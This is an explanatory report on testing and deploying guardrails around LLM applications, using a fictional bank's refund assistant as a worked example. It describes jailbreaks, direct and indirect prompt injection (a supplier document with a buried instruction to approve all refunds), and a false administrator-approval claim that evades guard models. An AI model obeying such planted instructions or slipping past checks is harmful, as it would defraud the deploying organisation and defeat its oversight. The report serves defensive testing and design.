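# Guardrail platforms for LLM applications: testing the components, combining them and red-teaming the whole system

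## What a guardrail platform does

A guardrail platform is a software product for organisations that run applications on a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It tests the parts of an application, places checks called guardrails around the model, records what happens to each request, and helps with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. Organisations want these platforms because an LLM's output varies from one run to the next and because attacking an LLM takes little skill. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a testing tool of the same name, counts anyone who is online and writes reasonably well as a potential adversary.

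### A refund request, step by step

A fictional bank has a customer assistant that answers questions from the bank's policy documents and can issue refunds through a tool, which is bank software that the model can call. A customer writes that the bank charged her the same £35 overdraft fee twice in March, and she wants one of them back.

Her message passes through a series of components called the LLM pipeline. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the usual ones. The first is an input filter, which screens the message before it reaches the model and may mask parts of it, such as a card number the customer pasted in. The application then adds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the bank's developers to be concise, discuss only this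 customer's accounts and follow the refund policy.

Next, a search component looks through the policy library and retrieves the page on duplicate fees. The page goes into the model's context along with the question, so the bank can change its refund policy without retraining anything. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

The model receives the system prompt, the policy page and the customer's message as one long text. From this it produces a draft reply and a tool call, which is a structured request for the refund software to pay £35 into a particular account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the decision whether to approve a refund as an example of a harder task that may need a more capable model than retrieval does. An output filter scans the reply for things like another customer's details. IMDA adds that in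 applications that can act, this filter may also check that a tool call is safe and valid before it runs. The refund software then makes the payment. The record of every step is called the request's trace.

### What counts as a guardrail

A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects an input, a retrieved text, an output or a tool call, and can stop or change it. The bank's input filter and output filter are both guardrails. Several guardrails around one model form a stack.

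Safety training is something else. During training, developers adjust the model itself so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, and the bank cannot easily alter that tendency afterwards. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper behind NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, call the results of training "embedded" rails and contrast them with "programmable" ones, which a developer writes and which run as a proxy between user and model. One of their experiments shows why the two need separate accounts. They took the most harmful prompts from a public red-teaming dataset and an equal number of ordinary requests for help, and sent them to the model gpt-3.5-turbo with and without an input and an output check. With both checks the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Without them the model already turned away 93%. So the guardrails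 accounted for about six of the 99 points, and a vendor who quoted the 99% as the work of its guardrails would be taking credit for the model's training. (The prompts were also a fixed list from 2023. Nobody was adjusting them to get past the checks.)

Access permissions are set in the bank's own systems and determine what the assistant's account may do, whatever anyone writes in the chat. The assistant can read this customer's transactions but cannot close her account. Ordinary software validation also differs from a guardrail, because it checks form. The refund tool, for example, always rejects an amount that contains letters. Most guardrails have to judge meaning, such as whether a message is a threat or only an angry complaint, and they get some of these judgements wrong, so the bank has to measure their error rate. IMDA says that tests of LLM applications must allow for probabilistic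 outputs, and that they complement ordinary unit, integration and system tests without replacing them. The line between validation and guardrails is not always clear, though. A simple pattern that masks card numbers is ordinary code, but it is still a guardrail if it sits in front of the model and changes what reaches it.

### Platforms and their neighbours

Some products with similar names do only one part of the job. A guard model is a trained classifier or LLM that judges whether a text or action breaks a policy. Llama Guard, a well-known early example, is a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on red-teaming data, and it labels a text "safe" or "unsafe", according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). Users can give it their own categories of harm. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies a weakness in that the verdict depends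 on how well the underlying LLM understands those categories. The bank could use such a model in its input filter, but it would still need something to test the retrieval, keep the traces and red-team the whole system.

A traffic gateway routes messages between applications and models. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists many outside guardrail products that its gateway can connect to. The gateway sends one of these products prompts, responses, attached files and tool calls, and the product applies the policy and can block or anonymise the content. At the bank, the gateway would carry the refund request and another product would decide whether to allow it.

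A monitoring dashboard shows what has already happened. It can show the bank that forty unusual refunds went out overnight, but somebody has to act to stop the next one. Robust Intelligence, a vendor whose platform tests models and protects them in use, treats monitoring tools such as Datadog and Splunk as outside systems that it sends data to.

### Attacks and error rates

NIST explains that LLMs take instructions and data through the same channel. Most attacks on these applications exploit that. The bank's rules, the policy page and the customer's message all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably marks which of them has authority.

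A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, a customer might ask how to hide money from the tax office as part of a story, hoping that the assistant will answer in character. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application, as when a customer types that the bank has suspended its refund rules for the day. These two categories overlap. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, through material that the application fetches. For example, a supplier might send the bank a fee schedule containing a buried instruction to approve all refunds. The bank files it in the policy library, and the assistant retrieves it while serving an honest customer.

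The security foundation OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks to LLM applications. According to SC Media, third place goes to excessive agency, which would include a refund tool with too much freedom. OWASP describes its guide as grounded in thousands of real incidents across AI security, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. The top ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement of the danger, not as a count of losses.

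Four numbers describe how well the defences hold:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that a guardrail catches. If testers send the bank's input filter 200 fraudulent refund requests and it stops 180, its recall is 90%.
- The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. If the same filter turns away 100 of 10,000 honest customers, the rate is 1%.
- The threshold is the score above which a guardrail acts. If the bank's filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and the bank lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the filter will catch at least as many frauds and annoy at least as many honest people.
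- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in an outcome graded as harmful. If red-teamers try ten wordings for each of 50 improper refunds and 25 of the 500 attempts pay out, each for a different refund, the bank can report 5% per attempt or 50% per refund.

Both figures in the last example are correct, so an attack success rate means little until the tester states what counts as one attack. IMDA uses "threshold" in a second sense, for the pass mark that an application must reach in testing, which is unrelated to a guardrail's score.

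Recall also does not simply add up across a stack, because two guardrails can miss the same harmful input, which is called a co-failure. If the bank's input and output filters both miss fraud written in Welsh, for example, the second filter adds no protection against it.

### The cycle of work

The bank starts with component tests, in which it tests one part alone or removes it and observes the change. These tests show where controls are missing, such as on retrieved documents, and the bank adds guardrails there. It then assembles the application and runs end-to-end tests through the same chat window that customers use. A grader, which can be a fixed rule, another LLM or a person, decides which of the resulting answers and refunds count as failures. The choice of grader affects all later measurements.

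Next, the bank runs attacks. A fixed list of test prompts covers the failures that somebody thought of in advance and misses rare ones. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per category of risk. That looks far too low. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of failing, 10,000 prompts will produce at least one failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% takes around 92,000. Both numbers are too large for the bank to write the prompts by hand, so it has people and software search for weak points. The most demanding form of this search is the adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt in response to the defence.

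Once the assistant is live, the bank monitors its traces and fixes the problems it finds. After each fix, the bank tests the assistant again, because the earlier results apply to the previous version. For example, if the bank tightens its input filter after a wave of fake fraud claims, the filter may start blocking customers who really have lost money to fraud.

### From toolkits to combined products

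Checks and tests began as separate tools. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails as open source on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). Cohen's *Right on Track*, NVIDIA's launch post, described three kinds of boundary: topical guardrails to keep a chatbot on its subject, safety guardrails for accurate and appropriate answers, and security guardrails to limit the outside applications it can connect to.

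The first public version of garak, a scanner, followed on 13 June 2023. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, which explores computer networks by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak's "probes" send adversarial prompts, up to thousands in a run, and its "detectors" score the responses. It can test anything that takes in text and returns text, so a bank can run the same probes on the bare model and on the finished assistant and compare the results.

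More tools arrived in 2024. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) reported a surge in open-source guardrail software, and said that NeMo Guardrails by then allowed a separate process at every step of the pipeline, including on retrieved text. The survey also criticized the toolkit's lack of cost control, since its checks make their own LLM calls and could make a simple request expensive. By January 2025, NVIDIA was presenting the toolkit as a way to orchestrate many policies at once.

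Vendors meanwhile began to sell testing and protection together. Robust Intelligence pairs "AI Validation", which automatically attacks a model and recommends guardrails, with "AI Protection", which runs guardrails configured from those findings. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* describes a similar process in which the customer runs red-team tests against an application and then generates a guardrail from the findings. Red Hat's product demonstration, *Guardrails and Evaluations Closed Loop AI Security*, presents the same idea and uses garak for the testing. These are vendors' own descriptions, and they establish what the products do. Robust Intelligence lists many attack techniques that its detections cover but gives no recall or false-block rate for any of them.

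### A forbidden topic and a refund cap

On the definition above, a line in the bank's system prompt such as "do not give investment advice" is not a guardrail. The line is text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model compares the answer with the rule or can hold the answer back. If a jailbreak works, the investment advice reaches the customer. Many people would still call the line a guardrail. IMDA describes the system prompt as setting the model's "initial instructions or guardrails", and *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes guardrails as working "usually by setting system prompts". The line may well do some good, and the bank should test it like any other component, but the bank should not count it as a second barrier behind the model.

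The topical rails in NeMo Guardrails are a less clear case of a guardrail. As Rebedea and colleagues describe them, an LLM first reduces the customer's message to a short description of its meaning. The software around the model then looks for that description among dialogue flows that the developer wrote. If it finds a match, the flow determines the next step, such as a refusal, and the model only words it. The rails count as guardrails because code outside the model selects the step, but the LLM can still misdescribe the message and cause the code to select the wrong one.

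Suppose the bank caps refunds at £100. If the payment system enforces the cap on everything the assistant's account does, the cap is a permission and applies however the request got there. If the platform enforces it by inspecting tool calls on their way to the refund software, the cap is a guardrail and covers only the calls that pass through the platform. People in the industry don't always use the terms this way. Cohen describes security guardrails that restrict an application to approved connections, which most security engineers would call permissions.

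The payment system is the better place for the bank's refund cap. NIST suggests designing on the assumption that a model able to take undesirable actions may take them, and a cap in the payment system still works when the model and every filter have failed. However, the cap can't check whether a refund is due. Twenty improper refunds of £95 would each fall under the cap and together cost the bank £1,900, so the bank also needs a daily limit and a guardrail that compares each refund with a fee the customer paid. The cap also complicates the scoring of attacks. If a red-teamer gets the model to request a £5,000 refund, the attack on the model has succeeded, but the cap blocks the payment and the bank loses nothing. The attack success rate therefore depends on whether the grader counts the request or only a completed payment.

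## Testing one component at a time

When the bank's assistant pays out a refund it shouldn't have, the input filter may have missed a fraudulent message, the search component (the retriever) may have fetched the wrong policy page, or the model may have received the right page and failed to follow it. An end-to-end test shows only that the assistant paid the refund, so the bank has to test each component separately to find the cause.

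### Isolation and ablation

IMDA describes two ways to test a component. In an isolation test, the tester takes the component out of the pipeline and feeds it inputs directly, much as a programmer runs a unit test. The bank could send 500 messages to its input filter and count how many it blocks, without calling the model. In an ablation test, the tester runs the whole application with and without the component and compares the results. Rebedea and colleagues ran an ablation test when they compared gpt-3.5-turbo with and without guardrails.

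The two methods can give very different numbers for the same filter. A filter that catches 90% of fraudulent messages in isolation may make almost no difference in an ablation test, because the model already refuses most of those messages. Ablation can also mislead. If the bank's input and output filters both catch the same fraud, removing either one changes nothing, and the bank might wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

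Component tests are useful even when the answers look right. IMDA gives the example of an application that produces a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. At the bank, this could happen when a customer asks whether she can get a duplicate overdraft fee refunded. The retriever returns a page about mortgage arrears, but the model still answers yes because its training data contained plenty of text about banks refunding duplicate charges. That answer matches the bank's rule, so the end-to-end test passes. A month later, the bank limits these refunds to fees less than 60 days old and updates the policy page. The assistant keeps answering yes for older fees because the retriever never gave it that page.

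### What to test in each part

Testing the retriever on its own requires a set of questions, the passages it returned for each one, and the passages it should have returned. Recall is the share of the right passages that the retriever found, and precision is the share of the returned passages that were right. IMDA suggests working on recall first, since models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high but the answers are still wrong, the model may be getting too much irrelevant text.

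It is hard to know which passages are right. One shortcut is to generate each test question from a known passage and count that passage as the correct result. This works badly when documents overlap. If the bank has both a fees page and an old FAQ that answers the same question, the test may mark the retriever wrong for returning the FAQ. Without reference passages, the tester can ask another LLM whether each returned passage is relevant, but that measures only precision, because it doesn't find the relevant passages that the retriever missed.

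The next test is for grounding, which means whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The tester splits the answer into separate claims and looks for support for each one. "We will refund one fee within five working days" makes a claim about the refund and a claim about the timing, so if the policy page mentions only the refund, the answer is half grounded. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, uses an approach closer to ablation, removing one piece of information at a time and checking whether the model still tries to answer. If the bank deleted its page on duplicate fees and the assistant kept answering confidently, the bank would know that the answer came from somewhere else. A fully grounded answer can still be wrong if the retrieved page is out of date.

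IMDA recommends testing the system prompt by ablation, using the same prompts that the tester used for end-to-end testing. Suppose the bank adds a line forbidding the assistant to reveal personal data. If disclosures rise, the bank needs to redesign the prompt. If they fall only slightly, it can add examples of the kinds of data that still leak. If they fall sharply but the assistant now refuses to tell a customer which address the bank holds for her, the line is too strict. IMDA also warns that fixing one type of failure can bring back another, so the bank should rerun the full test set after each edit.

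The tester can run the same cases on the model without the filters and the retrieval. If the model recommends decisions, the tester can also change a detail that should not matter. For example, the bank could submit the same refund claim under a man's name and a woman's name and see whether the recommendation changes. Problems in the model are the hardest to fix because they may require retraining or replacing it, so IMDA advises testing the more controllable parts before attempting either.

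The two main types of filter are rule-based filters, which look for listed words or close misspellings, and classifiers, which judge the text as a whole. Both need test material that resembles what they will process in use. An input filter needs customers' messages, and an output filter needs draft replies, including legitimate ones that contain a customer's own details. Results can also differ by language. In one of IMDA's case studies, tests of a manufacturer's internal chatbot by Vulcan, a security testing platform, showed that guardrails could pass in English and fail in Chinese.

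The test set must also include harmless messages that look harmful. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 prompts of this kind, but IMDA points out that an application with a narrow purpose may rightly refuse many of them as off topic. The bank would do better to write its own prompts, such as "How do I kill a direct debit?"

### Diagnosing a failing filter

IMDA sets out a procedure for diagnosing a filter that misses harmful content or blocks ordinary customers. The tester collects the filter's mistakes from earlier end-to-end tests and sorts them into misses and false blocks. The tester then recovers the score the filter gave each one, from the logs or by running the text through the filter again. The scores show whether the filter failed to detect anything or its threshold was badly chosen.

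Suppose the bank's input filter blocks messages that score 0.8 or higher and has missed 20 fraudulent ones. Twelve scored between 0.65 and 0.78, so the filter detected signs of fraud but the bank had set the threshold too high. Lowering it to 0.6 would catch these twelve. The other eight, all in Welsh, scored below 0.05, about the same as a question on branch opening hours, so a threshold low enough to catch them would block almost everyone. To catch them, the bank needs a filter that can handle Welsh, and it should check that the new filter doesn't just miss the same messages as the old one.

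False blocks can be sorted in a similar way. If harmless messages score just above the threshold, the bank can raise it, perhaps only for the affected category of content. If a customer who writes "I think I've been a victim of fraud" scores 0.97, the filter is probably reacting to the word "fraud", and a higher threshold won't help much. IMDA suggests narrowing the rules or giving the classifier examples of how to read such messages.

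*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical result from statistics to guardrails that make a single decision. For any miss rate the bank will accept, the information available to the filter determines a minimum false-block rate, and no combination of filters using only that information can do better. Better training can bring a filter closer to that minimum, but to go below it the bank has to supply more information, such as the customer's recent transactions.

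IMDA's procedure has two gaps. It starts from failures in end-to-end tests, so it leaves out every message that the input filter missed but the model then refused by itself. The bank has to run the whole labelled test set through the filter alone to find those messages. The procedure also needs scores, which some classifiers don't provide. Llama Guard normally returns only its verdict, so the tester can't tell whether it narrowly missed a message or missed it by a wide margin.

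### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose that the bank's filter has a recall of 95% and a false-block rate of 1%, and that 0.1% of the assistant's requests are harmful. Over 1,000,000 requests, the results look like this:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks 10,940 messages, but only 950 of them (under 9%) are fraudulent. Staff reviewing them would read between eleven and twelve messages for each real fraud.

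A typical test set would hide this problem. If the bank tests the same filter on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the filter correctly blocks 475 and wrongly blocks five, so about 99% of its blocks are correct. The share is this high because half of the test messages are harmful, compared with one in a thousand real ones. A vendor's figure for the share of correct blocks therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the proportion of harmful messages in the test.

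The bank would have to cut its false-block rate from 1% to about 0.095%, without losing recall, for half of its blocks on real traffic to be correct. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct blocks. When harms are rare, the false-block rate affects the share of correct blocks far more than recall does, and the bank needs many harmless test messages to measure that rate.

### How many clean tests are enough

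Suppose the bank runs n random cases and all of them pass. If each case fails independently with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases with no failures, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

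IMDA advises using at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the same rule, if 50 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, and with 200 prompts it could be as high as 1.5%. These sizes are enough to find common faults, but showing that a false-block rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless messages without one false block.

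The earlier correction to IMDA's estimate of 10,000 prompts uses the same formula. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the probability that all 10,000 pass is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For 99.99% confidence, 0.9999^n must fall to 0.0001, which requires about 92,100 prompts. Even 95% confidence requires about 30,000. At this failure rate, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, which may be how the mistake arose.

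All of this assumes independent cases drawn at random from the traffic the bank cares about. Test prompts often aren't independent. In another of IMDA's case studies, the testing company AIDX took 68 seed questions about sensitive topics and used LLMs to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts for a set of customer-service chatbots. If all 680 had passed, the rule would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But if the ten variants of a question tend to pass or fail together, the test contains closer to 68 independent cases, and the bound is over 4%. Attackers also look for inputs that fail rather than choosing them at random, so a failure rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't limit how often a determined attacker succeeds.

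### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Young gave each prompt to each model once and counted how often the model's verdict matched the expected one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, at 85.3%, followed by Allen AI's WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. The least accurate model scored 38.0%.

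Accuracy combines misses and false blocks in a single number, so it depends on the mix of prompts. Young's totals give 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones, so a filter that blocked nothing would score 35%. The Llama Guard models were not far from that, letting through 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but catching only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

Most of the prompts came from public datasets, and the developers of the guard models may have trained on them. Young therefore wrote 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a smaller IBM model, dropped least, by 6.5 points. Young suggests that training on the public benchmarks may have inflated the scores, and argues that buyers should judge guard models mainly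 by how well they handle unfamiliar prompts.

The drop in accuracy also reflects a change in the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A filter that never blocked anything would therefore fall from 38% accuracy to 7%, regardless of its training data.

For Qwen3Guard, the different mix explains only a small part of the result. Even if the model judged all 500 harmless public prompts correctly, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public ones to reach 91.0% overall. On the new prompts it was right 49 times, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. That leaves a fall in recall of about 49 points, well beyond the margin of error of 8.2 points that Young gives for the new set. (The rows in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The extra hundred are harmless ones, and counting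 them would change this estimate by about a point.)

The new prompts were both unfamiliar and subtler than many of the public ones, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations for the drop in recall. That would take new prompts in the same style as the old ones. Either way, the bank shouldn't rely on a published score, and it should keep some of its own test prompts private so that no vendor can train on them.

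A small drop isn't enough to recommend a model either, since a filter can be equally poor on both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had an overall accuracy below 80%. It and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B were the only two models that sometimes responded to a harmful prompt by writing the harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

### Harmful text and unauthorised actions

Guard models also have to catch different kinds of violation. Ray tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 tool calls that included policy violations, prompt injections and destructive actions. The model flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. Ray then tested it on material from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an AI agent from its task. There it flagged 54% of 35 attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of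 97 ordinary user tasks.

The samples are small. The 54% is 19 goals out of 35, which is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 70%. The formats also differed, because the curated set contained tool calls while the AgentDojo items were instructions without the surrounding conversation. Still, the difference is large, and the Llama Guard models had far lower recall on Young's prompts than on either of Ray's tests. A buyer can't assume that a guard model's recall on one collection of violations will hold for another.

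The main reason is that Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content, such as threats or sexual material, and an instruction to send £500 to a certain account contains none. The instruction may come from a customer paying her rent or an attacker stealing her savings. The difference is who gave it, so even a model that is very good at recognising threats has no basis for telling the two apart.

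Ray tested this point with 123 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same action and instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, where an attacker could have planted it. A filter that saw only the action would have to give both the same score. When Ray included the source, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A three-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. A half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair. A guard model therefore needs to know where an instruction came from and be capable enough to use that information.

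If Llama Guard 3 performed on the bank's traffic as it did on AgentDojo, and 1,000 of every million requests were harmful, it would block about 540 of the harmful requests and about 99,900 of the harmless ones. About one in 186 blocked requests would therefore be harmful.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, including ones that nobody has tested. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted such a proof for guard classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. These classifiers first convert a text into a long list of numbers. The final step, the classification head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues analysed only this final step.

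They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers it produced for each text. Treating each list as a point, they drew the smallest box that contained all the points, with a lowest and a highest value in each direction. Because the head only adds up weighted numbers, the lowest score in the box is always at a corner, which a short calculation can find. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every point in the box, which completes the proof.

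None of the three trained classifiers passed. With either one large box or several small ones, every box had a corner that scored below the threshold. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee used bell-shaped clouds of points instead of boxes. At the threshold that best balanced the two types of error, it covered 90% of the modelled harmful region for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for the one built on Llama 3.1 and 55% for the one built on BERT, an older language model. BERT's coverage reached 100% only with a much more cautious threshold.

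A failed proof doesn't give an attacker a way past the classifier. The researchers could not convert the failing corner back into text, and there may be no text that produces it. A successful proof would have applied only to toxic content similar to the 10,000 examples, and the single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back for testing. The step that converts text into numbers would have remained unproven, and the guarantee would not have covered a disguised request that ended up outside the box. A successful proof also would not have shown how often the classifier blocks harmless text. The box for GPT-2 contained many harmless texts, and a classifier that satisfied the proof would have had to block them.

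Ray describes a statistical guarantee that treats the guard model as a black box. The bank collects known violations, has the guard model score them and uses the scores to set the threshold. With 199 improper refund requests and a target of missing at most 5%, it blocks anything that scores at or above the tenth-lowest score. Averaged over repeated samples, the filter will then miss no more than 5% of new violations. This assumes that the new violations resemble the old ones closely enough that, if someone shuffled them together, nothing about their order would show which were which.

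With too few examples of violations, the only threshold that meets the target is one that blocks everything. A target miss rate of 5% for a single decision needs at least 19 known violations. If the assistant makes ten decisions in a conversation and the bank wants the 5% to cover all of them together, this method allows a miss rate of only 0.5% per decision, which needs at least 199 violations. Ray applied the method to 23 models on AgentDojo, and at the 5% target it produced a rule that blocked everything for all 23. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

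Attackers break the resemblance condition because they write new violations to get low scores. Ray measured the effect by adding one 16-token false claim of administrator approval to all 35 AgentDojo violations and keeping the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven models, including from 23% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. The results for the other three were inconclusive. The bank could compensate with a stricter threshold only if it had a proven limit on how much damage such rewording can do, and testing one false claim doesn't provide that.

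Ray advises using fallible judges only for questions that need judgement, and enforcing rules such as the bank's daily refund limit with ordinary software.

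## Placing controls around the model

Where the bank places a guardrail determines what text it can check and what it can still prevent. When the customer asks for her £35 overdraft fee back, the bank can place a check at four points: before the model, on the retrieved policy page, on the draft answer and before the refund tool runs.

### Following the refund request

An input check runs on the customer's message before the model receives it. It can spot a pasted card number or a familiar type of jailbreak. It can't verify that the bank charged the fee twice, because nothing has looked up the account yet, and it can't assess a refund that the model hasn't proposed yet. A customer can also spread an improper request over several messages that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it passes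 the check, because otherwise the blocked text goes back to the model on every later turn.

A check on retrieved text sits between the search component and the model. It can inspect text that the input check never received, such as the supplier's fee schedule with its buried instruction to approve all refunds. It can also remove just that passage and let the honest customer continue. It can't easily determine whether an instruction is authorised, because a sentence such as "approve duplicate-fee refunds under £50" could be planted or could be the bank's real policy.

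Some products make this check easy to leave out. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets developers limit its guardrails to the user's part of a prompt and skip search results, system instructions and conversation history. That would stop the bank's own pages about fraud from triggering the filter, but it would also leave the supplier's instruction unchecked. In June 2026 AWS added a way to run individual checks at any step of an application (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). According to AWS's *Concepts*, each text sent to these checks is labelled system, user or assistant. There is no label for documents or tool results, so the bank would have to submit the fee schedule under a label that doesn't fit. In Ray's paired examples, only the source of an instruction separated an authorised action from an unauthorised one.

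An output check receives the draft answer. It can find another customer's address or, if the bank also gives it the policy page, a promise of compensation that the page doesn't support. It can't stop a payment that the refund tool has already made. It also may not cover everything the model wrote. According to *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS's guardrails leave out the model's reasoning, so a model could reason its way around the refund policy and the check would receive only the polite reply.

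A tool check receives the proposed action, such as a payment of £35 into a particular account. This is the bank's last chance to stop the payment, and ordinary code can compare the amount with the fees the customer paid. The action alone doesn't show who asked for it, so OpenAI's prompt-injection check compares it with the user's request before the call. OpenAI runs the check again after the call because the tool's result is new text that the model will read.

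Developers can easily overestimate what these checks cover. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building assistants out of several cooperating agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the bank's front-desk agent hands the customer over to a refunds agent, an input guardrail attached to the refunds agent never runs. Tool guardrails apply to functions that the developer defined, but not to handoffs between agents, tools that OpenAI hosts or built-in tools such as the one for shell commands. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the bank is the refund tool.

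### What to do with a flagged request

Blocking is the simplest response and suits content the bank would never want to process, such as a request for someone else's account details. It works badly for honest customers' mistakes. If a customer pastes her card number into an ordinary question, the bank can redact the number and answer the question. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes both responses, and a developer can choose different ones for prompts and answers. Redaction removes information that later steps may need, so the refund tool should take the account number from the customer's login, not the chat.

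The application can also have the model try again. This suits faults that a second draft is likely to fix, such as a claim that the policy page doesn't support. It's a poor response to an attack, because each new draft is another chance to get past the check. Suppose the model keeps writing harmful drafts and the output check has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. A single draft gets through 10% of the time, but if the application allows three drafts, one of them gets through 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

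By default, OpenAI's library rejects an offending tool call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the whole run. The default is better for a customer who asked for £35 when the bank owed her £30, but it also lets an attacker learn which attempts failed.

Human review suits actions that are rare, costly and hard to reverse. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run pauses before the tool executes, and the application can save the run's state. When a reviewer approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes, so the reviewer decides on the exact refund that the model proposed. Staff time limits how many cases people can review. The filter in the earlier example, with a 1% false-block rate, flagged 10,940 of a million requests. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 547 hours. The bank could review refunds above £50, but probably not every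 message that mentions fraud.

Logging without acting is useful for a new check. The bank can run the check on real customers' messages for a few weeks and count its mistakes before it turns anyone away, but the check protects nobody until the bank switches on another response.

### Four product designs

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has the most built-in positions for controls, and its *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes five stages. Input rails can allow, alter or reject the customer's message. Retrieval rails filter the policy pages, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails control tools and their inputs and outputs, and output rails check the answer. The developer decides which to use, and *Guardrail Types* lists input and output rails as the most common. A bank that configured only those two would have no controls on its retrieved pages or its refund tool, even though the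 toolkit supports both.

Guardrails AI, a company with an open-source library of the same name, wraps the model call in a single object called a Guard. The application calls the Guard, the Guard calls the model, and components called validators test the model's output. The bank could attach one validator for personal data and another for unsupported claims. Because the Guard wraps only the model call, the bank would still need a control at the refund tool.

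OpenAI's Guardrails library replaces the software that an application uses to call OpenAI's models. A configuration file assigns checks to three stages. "Preflight" checks run before the model, "input" checks run at the same time as the model, and "output" checks run on its answer. A violation stops execution by default, though the developer can turn this off and write a different response.

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models, and its guardrails run on AWS's machines. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the service checks a prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the prompt violates any policy, the user gets a prepared message and AWS doesn't charge for the model. If the prompt passes but the answer fails, the customer pays for the model and both checks. AWS also updates the models behind these checks automatically and recommends that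 customers keep testing. A bank that measured 90% recall in March therefore can't assume that recall is still 90% in June, even if the bank has changed nothing.

| Product | Where it runs | Where it can check | What happens to streamed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Inside the application or as a separate service | Message, retrieved text, dialogue, tool calls, answer | By default, the user gets each chunk before the check |
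| Guardrails AI | Inside the application | Around the model call | The Guard returns validated results piece by piece |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Inside the application | Before, beside and after the model, and around tool calls | If the developer turns streaming on, text appears while the check runs |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | AWS's cloud | Prompt and answer, or any text the application submits | By default, the service checks each chunk before release |

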